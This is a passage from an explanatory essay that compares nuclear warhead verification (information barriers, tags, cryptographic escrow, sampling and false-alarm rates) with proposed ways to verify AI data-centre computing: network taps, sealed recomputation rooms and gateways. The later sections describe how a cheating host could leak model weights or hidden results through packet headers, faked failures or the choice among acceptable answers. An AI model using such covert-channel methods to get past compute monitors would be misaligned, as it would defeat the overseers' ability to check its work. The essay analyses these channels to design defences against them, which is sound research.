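Philippe and colleagues use bubble detectors, which have no electronics. Kowitt and colleagues, at MIT and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, use electronics but no computer. Their barrier has about 500 separate components, mostly common resistors, capacitors, diodes and transistors. The parts are large enough for either side to X-ray, test on a bench or cut open.

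A plastic moderator slows the neutrons, which then travel two metres to the detector. The circuit sorts them by arrival time, and so by energy, because faster neutrons arrive sooner. When the neutron source finishes a pulse, a capacitor starts charging at a steady rate, and its voltage serves as a clock. A gate opens when the voltage passes one preset level and closes when it passes another. Outside that window, the circuit sends the detector's signals to ground before anything can record them.

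The gate is an amplifier with 15 components, the only ones in the processing circuit that carry the raw signal. Later stages discard pulses of the wrong size, most of which come from gamma rays, and count the rest. A row of lights shows the total in binary. The operator times the measurement with a stopwatch.

For the demonstration, a foil of 91.7% enriched uranium represented the genuine item and a plate of depleted uranium the hoax. An encrypting foil like those in Engel and Danagoulian's experiment stood in the beam. Uranium-235 absorbs many of the neutrons that arrive about 56 microseconds after the pulse, so the team counted from 54 to 58 microseconds. They then counted from 95 to 105 microseconds, where neither of the main uranium isotopes absorbs strongly. Dividing the first rate by the second guards against a hoax that simply blocks neutrons of all energies. The last day's measurements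 came out as follows:

| Object | Counts in the uranium-235 window | Counts in the comparison window | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | 2,321 in 74 minutes | 3,713 in 44 minutes | 0.374 |
| Depleted uranium | 1,383 in 37 minutes | 2,918 in 37 minutes | 0.482 |

Combining the enriched-uranium results from two days gives a ratio of 0.372, with an uncertainty of 0.008. The hoax ratio has an uncertainty of 0.016. The two ratios differ by about six standard deviations, which chance alone would produce roughly once in a billion tries. A digital recorder run as a check gave similar ratios, 0.362 and 0.489.

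The six-sigma figure excludes a day when the neutron generator was unstable. Count rates for the same arrangement varied by more than 15% that day, and because the circuit measured the two windows one after the other, a change in the source between measurements could distort the ratio. After a correction, the two ratios were 0.382 and 0.465, only about 3.6 standard deviations apart. The correction also relied on a digital recorder, the kind of equipment the circuit is meant to replace. A second analog channel should solve the problem by measuring both windows at once, but the team has not built one yet.

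The inspector sees the counts, which reveal more than a red or green light would. The circuit limits the inspector to those few numbers, and the encrypting foil has to keep them from giving away the warhead's composition. In a separate test on tungsten, the team moved a narrow window step by step across one absorption line and reproduced its shape. They present this as a stricter way to check an object. It also shows why the parties must fix the windows beforehand, because an inspector who could choose enough of them would recover the spectrum the barrier is supposed to hide.

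The experiment was an easy test of warhead verification. The objects were flat, simple and at opposite extremes of enrichment. The team had no plutonium for this experiment, though they expect the circuit to work with it once they move the windows. They did not test whether the device could catch an object with the right material in the wrong shape.

The case for trusting the circuit is also incomplete. Somebody could still substitute a doctored component at the factory or during shipping. The paper sets out no certification procedure and does not say where the parts should come from, how many to destroy in testing or how often to repeat the checks. The 500 parts also exclude the detector, its high-voltage supply, the cables and the neutron generator, which would need their own checks. Even so, two suspicious governments could plausibly finish checking 500 visible parts, while nobody can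 yet say they could do the same for a modern chip.

### The price of simplicity

A digital system that records the whole spectrum lets experts analyse it again later to answer new questions, and its operators can reprogram it for another isotope. The Apple has much less processing power but can still be programmed, so Kowitt and colleagues say that it reduces the problem of trust without removing it, because somebody still has to check the software. Their circuit has no software, and changing what it measures means physically adjusting or replacing components.

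That rigidity is partly an advantage in an inspection, because a machine that is hard to adapt is also hard to misuse. But the parties would have to decide before the first inspection which neutrons to count and for how long. If someone later thought of a hoax that those counts could not catch, the parties would have to agree on a modified circuit and examine it from scratch.

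## What changes when the inspector must show that nothing is hidden?

A host that brings a warhead to an information barrier wants it to pass. If the container blocks too much radiation, a genuine warhead may fail and the host gets no credit for giving it up, so the host has good reason to help the measurement work. Someone who is hiding a warhead, or secretly training a banned AI model, wants the monitor to detect nothing. In that case the inspector has no object to test, and anything that weakens the signal helps the violator.

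*A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) divides warhead verification into counting the declared warheads, confirming that they are genuine, and gaining confidence that there are no undeclared ones. Attribute tests, templates and zero-knowledge comparisons help confirm that warheads are genuine. The team offers "no silver bullet" for undeclared warheads. A monitor against catastrophic misuse has to deal mostly with undeclared activity, because attackers don't declare their plans.

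### Measuring nothing

Showing that a particular container is empty can be easier than showing that it holds a warhead, because there is no warhead design to protect. Podvig (2023), in *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, bases an arms control proposal on this. The United States and Russia would move their shorter-range nuclear weapons from the bases that would use them to central stores. Inspectors would check only that the old storage sites were empty, so they would not need to know the number or type of warheads in the central stores.

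The proposal depends on having few places to check. The United States keeps about 100 of these bombs in Europe, reportedly at six air bases. Russia has about 1,800, but also at a small number of known sites. The proposal would not limit the number of warheads, and either side could later move them back.

In March 2023 Podvig's institute, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, tried out such an inspection at a former Swiss air defence base. Inspectors measured four containers in separate bunkers without knowing which two were empty. They used neutrons to look for plutonium and gamma rays mainly to look for uranium, which emits very few neutrons. Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues (2023), in *Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe*, report these results:

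| Contents | Measurement | Counts | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californium source | Neutrons | 4,485 | 28 |
| Nothing | Neutrons | 45 | 28 |
| 800 g of depleted uranium | Gamma rays, uranium band | 1,744 | 52 |
| Nothing | Gamma rays, plutonium band | 130 above background | 146 above background |

The inspectors found both sources easily, but one empty container set off an alarm and the other came close. The neutron alarm level was four standard deviations above the background, so chance alone should trigger it less than once in a thousand measurements. The extra neutrons were leaking from the californium in the next bunker. The team could not move the containers, so it had measured the background outdoors and missed the leak. Once the sources were gone, the count in the same bunker was only 1.5. A false-alarm rate calculated from counting statistics can therefore be far too low for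 a real site.

Shielding that can make a genuine warhead fail a test for presence can also help a hidden one pass a test for absence. The gamma-ray device therefore measures how much radiation from a known caesium source gets through the container. If too little does, the device reports an inconclusive result. The parties would also have to agree on the smallest object worth inspecting, because a host might store weapons partly disassembled.

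### Turning a limit into a ban

An inspector who finds nothing illegal in one bunker has learned nothing about the rest of the country. Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, observe that a total ban is easier to verify than a limit. One sighting of a banned missile proves a violation, but a missile of a limited type might be one of the permitted ones. They suggest making one tag for each weapon the treaty allows and attaching it to that weapon. Any untagged weapon is then illegal, so an inspector who finds one can prove a violation without knowing where the others are.

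Suppose a state hides 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area. Each inspection covers a random 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of finding each missile there. On average, one illegal missile is in the inspected part, so an inspection catches the state about 18% of the time. With four inspections a year, the chance of discovery within two years is

1 − 0.82<sup>8</sup> ≈ 80%

The number of legal missiles makes no difference. Fetter and Garwin also describe a secret roster of tags. An inspector could ask whether a particular tank was allowed in a particular zone and would get only a yes or no.

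Tags work only if inspectors have some chance of seeing the weapons, and a state could hide an untagged stockpile until just before a war. Tags also don't help when the definition of what must be tagged is vague. If an inspector finds an armed man in uniform without a soldier's tag, the host can say he is a customs officer.

Hosts may not want inspectors to attach devices to warheads, for reasons of safety and secrecy. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* revives a Sandia idea from the early 1990s, the "buddy tag", which stays near the warhead without touching it. At a short-notice inspection, the host has to show one tag for each warhead at the site. A motion sensor in the tag reveals whether someone has just moved the tag.

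Glaser and colleagues give the example of a state that declares 50 warheads but has 60. It has only 50 tags, so a site with some of the extra warheads may have more warheads than tags. The tags can also protect an honest host. If inspectors find warheads at an unexpected site, perhaps there for maintenance, the tags show that they are part of the declared total. But the basic scheme does not detect whether the host has replaced a genuine warhead with a mock-up, so it would still need an instrument that can identify a real one.

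### Declarations sealed in advance

An inspector wants a declaration to be correct (everything on it is true) and complete (nothing is missing). In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) note that most states are reluctant to declare their warheads at all. A full list of North Korea's nuclear sites could also serve the United States as a list of targets.

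Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, propose that North Korea commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it gradually:

1. The host lays a grid over the map, with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart. This gives 7 × 6 × 60<sup>2</sup> = 151,200 points.
2. For every point, it makes a commitment either to a description of the site there or to the statement that there is none.
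3. It hashes these commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left. It publishes that hash.
4. To open one point, it reveals the entry and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the published one. This reveals nothing about any other point.

Probably only 100 to 200 of the points would have a site, but the empty entries make the scheme useful for checking completeness. If American intelligence suspects a particular valley, the United States can name the grid point and ask North Korea to open its entry. If the entry describes a site, inspectors can visit later as planned, and if it is empty, they can check the valley in a special inspection. North Korea cannot change its answer after learning which valley the Americans suspect.

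Opening points at random would achieve little, because about 99.9% of them would be empty and someone would still have to visit each one. The method depends on inspectors having good enough intelligence to suspect the right valley and on the host letting them in.

In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) apply commitments to individual warheads, supplying the cryptography for the warhead "passports" of Pomper and colleagues. Whenever someone moves or services a warhead, its owner records the time, place, operation, components and staff, along with the hash of the previous record. The owner then sends its rival a commitment to the new record and a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeys the treaty's rules.

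In one example, a rail journey between two Russian sites must take 72 to 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, Russia cannot produce the normal proof and has to declare an exception and explain it. Every commitment uses both an American and a Russian hash function, so neither side has to trust the other's. In tests, preparing a proof took about 37 minutes and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds.

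The commitments initially hide even the number of warheads. When one side challenges the other to open part of a record, the answer can reveal more than the opened fields. If a record shows maintenance in Texas and the rules imply that the warhead had not moved since the previous record, the challenger also learns the earlier location.

The proof covers only warheads that have passports. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries keep accurate internal inventories because losing track of a warhead is dangerous and false records might conflict with satellite images. These are good reasons to trust the records of the ordinary stockpile, but they are less convincing for a small reserve that a government deliberately leaves out. Perry and Zhukov expect their system to work alongside on-site inspections.

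It is much easier to show that nothing is hidden when everyone already knows all the possible hiding places. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, suggest that a state could prove on its own initiative that some of its missile silos are empty. It would commit to a declaration, use public random numbers to choose which silos to open, and let satellites photograph them. Silos are large and fixed in place, so other countries can be fairly sure that they know about all of them, but they have no complete list of the world's computers or laboratories.

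### What inspectors have missed

About 50 years ago, the IAEA began applying comprehensive safeguards, under which states declare their nuclear material and inspectors check it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under these safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria instead built secret facilities, and the safeguards were not enough for the agency to detect them.

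Iraq's secret programme used buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited. The programme's discovery after the 1991 Gulf War led to the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work. Baker calls the stronger system nearly untested against secret weapons programmes. Baker knows of no major failure under it, but the record would not include a violation that nobody discovered.

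Even with this access, it takes a long time to show that nothing is hidden. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements had undeclared nuclear material or activities. Uranium and plutonium are among the easier things to look for, because they are relatively rare and give off radiation.

### How many random checks are enough?

Inspectors can save time and protect secrets by checking only a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the items violate the rules, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one violation is

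1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of items violate, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. The size of the whole collection hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The share of violations matters a great deal:

| Share of items that violate | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
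| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

These figures assume that a check always detects a violation and that every item is on the list. If the host leaves its illegal items off the list, the inspector could check every item on it and find no violations.

Sampling suits a treaty between states because finding one hidden warhead proves that the government has cheated, and the inspector can then investigate everything else. But catching one of many unconnected individuals reveals little about the rest. A single missed violation could also be the catastrophe, so a monitor for rare misuse has to check almost everything.

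### Why most alarms would be false

Checking everything creates a different problem, which is false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks a million items, ten of which are violations. If it detects 99% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent items, it will flag about 1,000 innocent items along with about ten violations.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
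| Innocent items | About 1,000 | About 999,000 | 999,990 |

Only about one alarm in a hundred indicates a real violation. If every alarm lets someone read the data, the monitor exposes about a thousand innocent items to find ten violations. Frequent users would be the most likely to have innocent data exposed. If the errors were independent, a customer with a thousand innocent items a year would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm.

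The same error rate would hardly matter for warheads. Inspecting 100 genuine warheads would carry only about a one in ten chance of any false alarm, and experts could spend days finding the cause.

Catching the last 1% of violations would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to one in 100,000 would leave about ten false alarms, so roughly half of all alarms would be real. Adding a second automatic test instead, with the same error rates as the original, would leave nearly ten real alarms and one false one if the two tests made independent mistakes. But their mistakes would probably overlap, because legitimate research on a dangerous virus might trigger both for the same reason.

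### Which conditions carry over?

Warhead barriers have only had to work under favourable conditions. The parties can define what should fail inspection, the material has a stable physical signature, and a deployed missile can supply a reference item. There are also relatively few warheads and plenty of time to investigate.

| Condition | AI computing | AI use | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| A definable violation | Partly: for example, an undeclared training run above a set size | Rarely: the same question can serve research or an attack | Partly: parties can list pathogens but not intentions |
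| A stable physical signature | Partly: large data centres need many chips and a lot of power | No: the signal is the meaning of a text | Partly: known DNA sequences, but not ordinary equipment |
| A reference item | Partly: someone can rerun a recorded computation | No: only examples that people have judged | Partly: sequences of known pathogens |
| Few items | Yes for the largest data centres, no for all chips | No | Yes for the highest-risk laboratories, no for DNA orders |
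| Time to investigate | Often, if the alarm comes early in a long training run | Rarely: answers take seconds | Sometimes: a company can hold an order before shipping it |

AI computing is the closest match, although inspectors would still need a way to check what the chips had done without taking the host's data. AI use meets almost none of the conditions. In biology, the match depends largely on whether the monitor is looking for a known sequence in a DNA order or trying to work out what a laboratory is for. As Daley points out, a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents.

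Baker is cautiously optimistic that the main foreseeable problems in verifying large-scale AI training would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control overcame, provided that two things happen first. Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways of inspecting chips that protect the host's secrets. Governments would also have to set up a limited verification system that they could expand quickly when the political will arrived. Baker calls these "tall orders". The conclusion applies only to training on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, not to what people later do with a model.

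Later assessments emphasise how AI inspections would differ from weapons inspections. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) note that chemical inspectors can check whether sarin is present, whereas AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The chemical weapons rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The paper also proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically, because governments rarely demand an inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally. This would avoid the political obstacle, but false alarms would also trigger inspections.

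Danger alone does not produce strong verification. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as how deeply inspectors could look and whether inspections were automatic. START I scored 59 and the Biological Weapons Convention 19. The team chose the weights behind the scores, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to them. Wan and colleagues think politics explains such outliers better than the weapons' danger does. For AI, they expect reporting rules and agreed triggers to be much easier to introduce than deep access to systems and training data.

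### Better detection, better spying

Daley argues that better analysis could make an agreement harder to reach, even if it helps find hidden activity. He considers a deal in which the United States and China declare in advance every AI training run above a certain size. AI could help each side find an undeclared run in sparse data, but it could also help them learn more about each other's laboratories from the data that show compliance.

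Daley expects these effects to feed on each other. A state that fears what its rival might infer will share less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the deal can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which need more data and so increase the fear of spying. In the nuclear test-ban debate, for example, opponents emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat trying to muffle an underground explosion. Muffling was a real possibility, but the science did not settle how much weight to give it.

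One reply is that the two kinds of improvement can happen in different places. Better software inside an information barrier could recognise violations more accurately while still releasing only a yes or no. The rival's analysts cannot learn more from that answer than it contains, however skilled they are. Better analysis could also expose fewer innocent items. In the example of a million checks, reducing the false-alarm rate from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would cut the number exposed from about a thousand to about ten.

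This reply works best against a monitor that gives a few fixed answers, and is weaker against one that regularly reports chip and power use. Rivals can combine even a short answer with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. But they can study those sources without any agreement, so the host should ask how much the monitor adds to what they already know.

Daley accepts that careful design can reduce the leak. He cites research that measured and reduced unnecessary disclosure in six limited verification tasks, but notes that the research did not test a whole system against a hostile state. He also wants the parties to test equipment together before their negotiating positions become fixed. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring system. AI changes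 too quickly for that timetable, so Daley proposes short rounds of testing that governments, AI companies, chip makers and independent scientists could begin unofficially.

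## Can a data centre show what it computed without handing over its data?

Computing is easier to inspect than a warhead in one respect, because it can be repeated. An inspector needs a second warhead for comparison to tell whether the first is genuine. To check whether a data centre ran a particular AI model on a particular question, someone can run the model on that question again and compare the answers. The problem is doing this without giving the inspector the model or the question.

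Some of the people who build AI now want tools of this kind. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reported over 1,200 signatures the next day, and Willison (2026) gives the number as 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Asking for tools is a much smaller step than letting a rival's inspectors in, but the signatories work at companies that would be inspected.

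Researchers outside the United States are also interested. In November, the Safe AI Forum published a paper by Chinese and Western researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that each country could check, using oversight, proofs or infrastructure. The researchers say that the methods vary in maturity and that finding practical arrangements will take more research and testing.

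### What there is to check

AI data centres do two main kinds of work. Training creates a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. An agreement might limit some machines to inference. Amodo gives two further examples of claims to check: that the model in use has passed certain safety tests, and that a training run is using the agreed code and data.

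The host has a lot to protect. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, which may have cost billions of dollars to develop. The training code and data are trade secrets too, and the requests contain customers' private information.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the inspector's job into four tasks:

- confirm that the host really did the work it declared, in the way it declared
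- confirm that the declared work follows the rules
- confirm that the known machines did no other large jobs
- confirm that there are no hidden data centres

A host that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspector does worst, so excellent checks on declared work are of little use if half the machines' time is unaccounted for.

How much detail the inspector needs depends on the rule. A power meter might distinguish training from inference, but it would not show whether the model answering requests was the approved one. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research organisation, argues that totals such as power use are too coarse to stop secret AI development. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every run of a model, far more detail than any warhead inspector has asked for.

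### Sampling work that the host has already sealed

The closest relative of an information barrier in AI is a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. It is a proposal, and it invites experts to say what it gets wrong. The system would work as follows:

1. The parties isolate a group of AI servers so that everything going in or out passes through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. For inference, a group could be as small as a few hundred chips.
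2. The tap calculates a hash of each batch of traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector. It does not know whether a batch contains a customer's question, the model's answer or a software update.
3. The host stores the traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that states what the hashes cover.
4. The inspector later picks some hashes at random. The host has to bring the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre.
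5. The room contains at least three small groups of computers, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each group checks the data against the hashes and runs the declared work again.
6. If the results match, the computers screen the work against the rules. For example, they check whether the model was on the approved list.
7. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the room releases a minimal answer. When nothing is wrong, this could be just the hashes that they checked.

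The hashes commit the host to its records before it knows which ones the inspector will choose. If the host cannot produce the data, or the data do not match the hash, it fails the challenge. If the recomputation gives a different result, or the computers' results differ from one another, the parties have to investigate.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable even in a very large data centre. Cankaya also assumes that a cheating state wants to stay in the agreement. Such a state has to avoid detection every time, so a modest chance of being caught may deter it. The assumption is reasonable for a treaty, but it fails for someone who needs to succeed only once and does not care about the consequences.

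The design has a lot in common with the AVNG, which collected a detailed measurement of plutonium and let out only three lights. It also differs in ways that matter to the host:

| | AVNG | Cankaya's design |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Radiation from one container | All traffic to and from the servers, plus the models needed to check samples |
| How long the data last | Until the measurement ends | As long as the agreement requires |
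| What the equipment tests | Three fixed properties | Whatever the approved software tests |
| What comes out | Three red or green lights | Hashes of everything, then a verdict on each sample |

Cankaya regards long storage as an advantage because better software could later find a violation that today's software would miss. But customers' conversations might then stay on file for years. The inspector would never hold them, but a thief or the host's own government might gain access to them. With flexible software, the parties would not need new equipment each time the rules changed, but the host would have to check every new program for queries that reveal too much.

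### Glass instead of a trusted chip

Cankaya cites TRIS and an earlier information barrier called CIVET as precedents for a sealed system that analyses secrets and releases only a conclusion. But warhead research never produced complex electronics that two rivals could both trust, so Cankaya concludes that AI verification should stop looking for a chip both sides trust. In this design, each side needs to trust only its own computers, and the parts that both must trust contain no digital logic.

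The most important of these parts is the fibre-optic splitter, which sends the light from one cable into two. The simplest kind is two fibres with their glass cores fused. Either side can inspect the splitter under a microscope, or swap in a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

If the inspector supplies the tap, the host may worry that it will send out secrets along with the hashes. A splitter therefore gives the host a copy of everything the tap sends, which the host compares with hashes it calculates from its own copy of the traffic. A secret could still be hidden in the timing or colour of the light, so the host's own device turns the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it on at times the host chooses. That device could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the device's output to the tap for comparison. Neither side has to trust the other's electronics,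 because each can check everything the other's electronics send.

The sealed room needs powerful AI chips, which are too complicated to inspect. Cankaya proposes using a small, simple computer to control a fast one that nobody has to trust. The small computer gives the fast one the model and the question but not the answer the host recorded, so a rigged chip can get the answer right only by doing the calculation.

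This arrangement only reduces the problem of trust, because both sides still need to be sure that no other cable, radio signal or person carries information past the splitters. Cankaya assumes constant physical monitoring of the people, the cabling and the perimeter, and random inspections of the equipment.

The two sides can also tolerate very different amounts of leakage. Keeping hidden communication below about a thousand bits per second may be enough to stop a host from secretly using its servers. In the sealed room, the inspector's computers work directly on the host's secrets, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. The room might contain only three racks, so it would be easier to guard than a whole data centre, though there would be more rooms to protect if every data centre had its own.

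### Closing the ordinary exits

A host could do forbidden work on monitored machines and hide the results in traffic that looks innocent. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a gateway between the data centre and the outside world to make this harder.

Every packet of internet traffic has a header, a label with information such as where the packet is going. Some entries in the header can take almost any value and could carry a hidden message, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers. To prevent either side from choosing these numbers, each first commits to a number of its own. They then reveal their numbers and combine them into a result that neither could have predicted. TRIS protected its signing key in much the same way. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing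 could carry a message too.

Some information could still leak, because a host could pretend that a machine had failed and use the timing as a signal. For a data centre with 200,000 chips, the paper estimates about 96 genuine failures a day. Faking failures at that rate, with each carrying at most 13 bits, would leak roughly 1,000 bits a day, which is too little to transmit a model or most other useful results.

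Far more could leak through the AI's own answers. When the inspector has to accept small numerical differences between the original answer and the recomputed one, a host can hide information in the choice among acceptable answers. The paper puts this at about 0.1 bits per token, a token being a word or part of a word. If each of the 200,000 chips produced 2,000 tokens a second, the total would be

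200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, a one-terabyte model could leave the building in under three days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is busy and the host controls every answer, but it shows that the gateway is not much use without accurate recomputation.

The gateway also cannot prevent secret work whose result is very short. Cankaya and Kryś's team say that ruling out such work requires other evidence about what the machines are doing, such as data from taps on the cables between servers.

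### Why the same calculation can give different answers

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, a calculator that keeps only three significant figures rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

AI chips add huge quantities of numbers, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. Changing the order can change the result, usually by a tiny amount. But a language model chooses each token from a list of probabilities, and when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one it picks. The rest of the answer may then differ too.

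One solution is to accept answers that are close enough. DiFR, a method Amodo is using in its pilot, tests statistically whether the declared model could have produced the recorded answer. Like the tolerance in a warhead template, this leaves some room for cheating.

The other solution is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya says the host would have to record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how the work was divided among the chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes while the model runs, so the extra record can be as small as one number per step. Software can then repeat the additions in their original order, even on a different kind of chip.

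Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using software that was not designed for speed. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed warned that imitating an AI chip in software can take about 10,000 times as much computing as running the chip itself. That could be practical for a small sample, but not for checking everything. Rerunning the work on the same type of chip would be much faster, and the small computer that withholds the answer is meant to make this safe. Cankaya and colleagues also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that gives the same results whatever the batch size, supposedly with little loss of speed. If others adopt it, exact recomputation will become much easier.

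Training is harder to check than inference because the chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. The monitored group might have to include the whole data centre, or the parties would need to tap much faster internal cables. Inspectors could rerun random segments of the training, but Baker's team notes that a host might be able to fake records of training it never did, which would take further tests to catch.

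### Six layers of evidence

Baker, Kulp and their co-authors interviewed 18 experts and concluded that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. Each layer could in principle cover all four tasks by itself, and a cheat would have to get past all six.

| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Make the chips sign records of their own work | Neither side can easily check the chips |
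| Network taps | Compare the traffic with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Compare power use and other readings with the declared work | Small violations disappear in the measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Look for contradictions in what staff say | Some people lie well |
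| National intelligence | Look for violations without the host's help | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The sensors can help show whether the declared work accounts for everything the machines did, which recomputation does not establish. If a data centre uses much more power than its declared work requires, or takes much longer than it should, it may also be running undeclared work. A power meter collects far less secret information than a tap, but an error of a few per cent in its readings could hide thousands of chips in a very large data centre.

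Another check, suggested by Cankaya, is to fill a machine's memory with random data and then request pieces of it at unpredictable moments. If the machine answers correctly and quickly enough, it has little memory left for anything else. Filling the main memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives would take hours, so the method is better suited to occasional use.

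The last three layers need the least new technology. AI development has involved many people who could report a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. Baker's team warns that automation could reduce these numbers. The team also expects that states could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

All six layers are meant for work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, such as training the most advanced models or serving them to millions of customers. They leave small computer users alone. But a terrorist group might need only a few chips or an ordinary customer account, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that using an advanced model may be dangerous even on a small scale. These designs are therefore much better suited to checking what states and companies build than to finding one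 dangerous user.

### How soon, and at what cost?

Harack, Trager and colleagues are the most optimistic about timing. In their 2025 report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, they judge that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but could be within a few years, given serious effort. They propose two ways to produce the commitments. One relies on security features that some AI chips already have, and the other uses new devices attached to the network. In both cases, the parties would check the underlying data in a neutral data centre they had built and secured together. Cankaya prefers a room on the host's site, so that no secret has to leave the building, even encrypted.

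Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years to reach enough machines. The estimate of several months looks optimistic for a whole system, because they also say the difficulty, cost and time of installing the network devices at scale are unknown.

The other cost figures are partial. Cankaya and Kryś's team expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with relatively cheap parts. Cankaya's target for the complete system is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but this is a requirement, not an estimate. According to Baker and colleagues, precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of sensors or taps, one for every chip. Using one for each rack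 of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

### What people have built

Most of the parts exist in some form, but the complete system does not. Cankaya's survey of earlier work and the gateway paper give the following picture:

| Part | Built or demonstrated | Still proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Ordinary taps, such as those that monitor trading at the Frankfurt stock exchange | A tap that releases only hashes and that both sides can check |
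| Gateway | A simulation, and a reprogrammed network switch that removes hidden messages | A dedicated device that neither side has to trust |
| Exact recomputation | Software for a small model | A fast version for the largest models |
| Sealed room | Separate components | The room as a whole |
| Screening software | Early demonstrations with AI inspectors | Software that resists deliberate deception |

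The gateway simulation handled about 39 million bits per second. A typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion, roughly 2,500 times as much. Specialised hardware should be far faster than a simulation written in Python, and the reprogrammed switch has already worked at full speed. However, Cankaya and colleagues say they still need to test their design in hardware.

Two pilots are trying to combine the parts. In one, Amodo is building a recomputation system with taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It is also working on hashing traffic, measuring power and wiping memory. Its post describes work in progress and gives no results.

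The second pilot focuses on attacking the equipment. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the company is fitting monitors to two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute. The monitors are meant to check where the computing takes place, whether the machines' activity matches the declared jobs, and which model is loaded. Unlike Cankaya's design, this one relies partly on sealed areas inside the chips.

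The institute will try to break the system, and Lucid will not see the test plan beforehand. They must agree on publication rules before testing starts, and the results will come out even if they are bad. This is a good arrangement, because companies that sell security equipment have a reason to choose easy tests. The project has 18 months to meet its targets, which include estimating the amount of computing from power use to within 10% and detecting when someone moves the chips without permission.

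Lucid Computing says this system will not be good enough for a treaty. Nobody has worked out how to extend it from 16 chips to 100,000. The power target is also too loose for a large site. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an estimate that was 10% too low could miss the work of about 10,000 of them.

The attacks matter because the field has neglected them. Lucid cites a progress review by Amodo, which found that the algorithms had advanced a lot but that recomputation server security, tap installation and physical security were behind schedule. The review also found that efforts to break recomputation systems had not started.

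### Machines that nobody declared

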